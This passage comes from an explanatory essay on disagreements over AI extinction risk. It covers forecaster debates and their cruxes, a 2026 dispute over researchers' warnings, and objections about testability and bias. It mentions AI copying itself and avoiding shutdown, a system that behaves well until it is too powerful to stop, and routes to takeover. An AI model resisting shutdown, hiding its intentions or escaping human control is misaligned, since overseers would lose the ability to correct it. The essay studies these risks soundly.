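Even the worried group's small move wasn't entirely due to the debate. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk was getting from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

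The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that events would answer by 2030 and that would change their estimates. In one of the institute's illustrations, a worried forecaster starts at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening, and that it would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two possibilities have to average out to her current view:

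$$0.2\times6.2\%+0.8\times29.7\%\approx25\%$$

The more likely answer would therefore change her estimate by less than five points. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow a typical disagreement from 22.7 points to 21.5.

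The sceptics generally said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. The break-ins of 2026 are at least partly such a demonstration, so it would be worth asking the same people again.

The two groups agreed about step 1, with both thinking it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics doubted the danger itself much less than they doubted that it would arrive this century. Over the next thousand years, they put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI at 30%, close to the worried group's 40%.

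Part of the gap may also come from the institute's definition, which covered only extinction or a collapse of the population or economy that lasted at least a million years. It excluded a future in which humanity prospered but had permanently lost its influence to machines. One commenter on the results, who otherwise largely agreed with the worried group, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind.

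The institute traces much of the remaining disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps, while the worried group started from the fact that humans have driven many less clever animals extinct. Both observations are true, and evidence from the next few years may do little to show which is the better guide to AI.

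This stubbornness also appears in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the AI study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

### The dispute of September 2026

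On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. In posts reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that executives express this fear more openly in private.

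*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies Evan Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment science lead. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Coxon's statement covers the period up to around 2030, and Hubinger's extends to 2036. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* combines them into a chance of more than 10% this decade, which neither man had said.

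Coxon and Hubinger also think current models are not an extinction threat. Coxon told CNN that the worst they could do was hack into things and perhaps damage infrastructure, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Both men fear AI that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Their short timelines therefore depend heavily on step 3, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and the evidence for runaway improvement is still mixed.

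Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, who made the best-known case for gradual progress, also warned of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This doesn't contradict his earlier view, because his gradual scenario was always fast by historical standards. But he was talking about losing control, which could happen without extinction.

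Well-known people's estimates are hard to compare for the same reason. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Yann LeCun at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton and Christiano at about 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100%, all from before the dispute. In 2023 Christiano estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only a 22% chance of an AI takeover. Hinton has said that his own impression is above 50%, but that he usually says 10 to 20% to account for less worried colleagues.

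### Where people leave the argument

Hardly anyone in the September dispute joins Klainerman in rejecting step 1. If LeCun's doubts about language models are correct, that alone would only postpone the danger. His estimate of the risk is close to zero because he also rejects step 4, in which machines displace or overpower people. In a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that the urge to dominate evolved in social animals and doesn't come with intelligence. Hubinger could accept this and still worry, because a system may seek power as a means to another goal.

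Heidy Khlaaf, Herbert Lin and Eric Xing doubt step 4 for more physical reasons. Xing objects that deadly pathogens are hard to make. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, points out in the CNN report carried by Scripps News that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB drive. Her example also shows that software can reach an isolated facility if a person carries it in, knowingly or not, though damaging equipment is much easier than launching a missile. Lin, who studies nuclear risk at Stanford, accepts that AI amplifies some dangers of nuclear war but thinks the main danger is still the weapons themselves.

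Soares replies that he fears an AI that could "start from almost nothing" and make its own weapons, not one that takes existing weapons. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, describes a route to catastrophe that requires much less ability from the AI. He told the Los Angeles Times that people are handing more and more decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war. Khlaaf's point about isolated systems is a weaker answer to Krueger's argument, because people would give AI access themselves.

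Other optimists disagree with step 5. The Los Angeles Times describes their view that people, companies and governments fix problems as they emerge, as they did with the Y2K bug. This is a good reason to expect people to survive early accidents, but it is less reassuring about a system that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop, because people might not survive its first serious failure. Programmers also knew when the Y2K bug would cause problems and could fix it beforehand.

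### Can anyone test the claim?

Khlaaf's most general objection is that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show them to be wrong. She compares the extinction warnings to religious arguments. Her objection has some force against Hubinger's 10%. Suppose someone considers his estimate and a sceptic's 0.1% equally credible, and humanity is still here in 2036. Hubinger had given that a 90% chance and the sceptic 99.9%, so the probability that Hubinger's estimate was the right one falls only from 50% to:

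$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.999}\approx47\%$$

If humanity survives, that will be only weak evidence against a researcher who gave a higher estimate of the risk, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to check the estimate. A sceptic's estimate of 0.1% is just as hard to test. This difficulty is a reason to distrust precise numbers from either side, not a reason to think the risk is low.

Engineers can estimate the risk of reactor accidents that have never happened because they know how often pumps and valves fail and can work out which combinations would cause a meltdown. Nobody has comparable failure rates for superintelligence, so an estimate of 10% rests on judgement.

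Parts of the argument can be tested, though. Researchers can measure whether AI research speeds up without more people or chips, and whether agents resist being shut down. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and it should be clear by then whether they are. Soares's claim that a superintelligence would find methods beyond human imagination is harder to test, because no known physical obstacle could count as evidence against it.

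How much evidence is needed depends on the action it would justify. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the possible harm is so large that even weak evidence should be enough for people to take a warning seriously. That seems right for funding research or inspecting AI companies. Xing wants measurable evidence and a physical chain of cause and effect before governments legislate, which is more reasonable for a costly measure such as a long ban than for an inspection. Even some of the sceptics in the eight-week debate were uneasy, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

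### Bias on both sides

Critics often say that people who warn about extinction are serving AI companies. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that said talk of all-powerful AI attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. The *Los Angeles Times* describes cynics who make nearly the opposite charge, that leading companies stress the danger because they want regulation that would keep out new competitors. Either charge could be true of a particular company, but the same warning can't easily both weaken the case for regulation and strengthen it.

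Neither charge fits Coxon very well. He left Anthropic after four months, and none of his equity there would have vested until six months, according to Mint. He also said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, an odd concession for someone trying to make the most damaging case he could. He did gain a lot of attention, as his post got more than 125 million views. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, but saying that the company has no plan for its most dangerous product is not obviously marketing.

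People can also have a financial incentive to play down the danger. Field's industry respondents were more likely than the academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, although the difference was small and only about 18 respondents were from industry.

Who takes part affects the results of these studies as well as the surveys. The effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended the worried participants in the eight-week debate. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who may be used to short-term questions where expecting little change often works well.

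Each side also has a psychological explanation for the other's views. Lin thinks programmers predict unlimited progress because they find it seductive to bring a machine to life. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) sorts sceptics' objections by the kind of mistaken thinking behind them, which assumes from the start that the sceptics are mistaken. Yampolskiy has put the chance of catastrophe at 99%. These explanations may well describe why some people hold their views, but they don't help anyone decide whether the views are correct.

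A more serious problem is that people within each camp influence one another. In the eight-week debate, both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is mostly reasonable, because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that new evidence has appeared. But it also means that the opinions of ten worried colleagues, or ten sceptical ones, are not independent.
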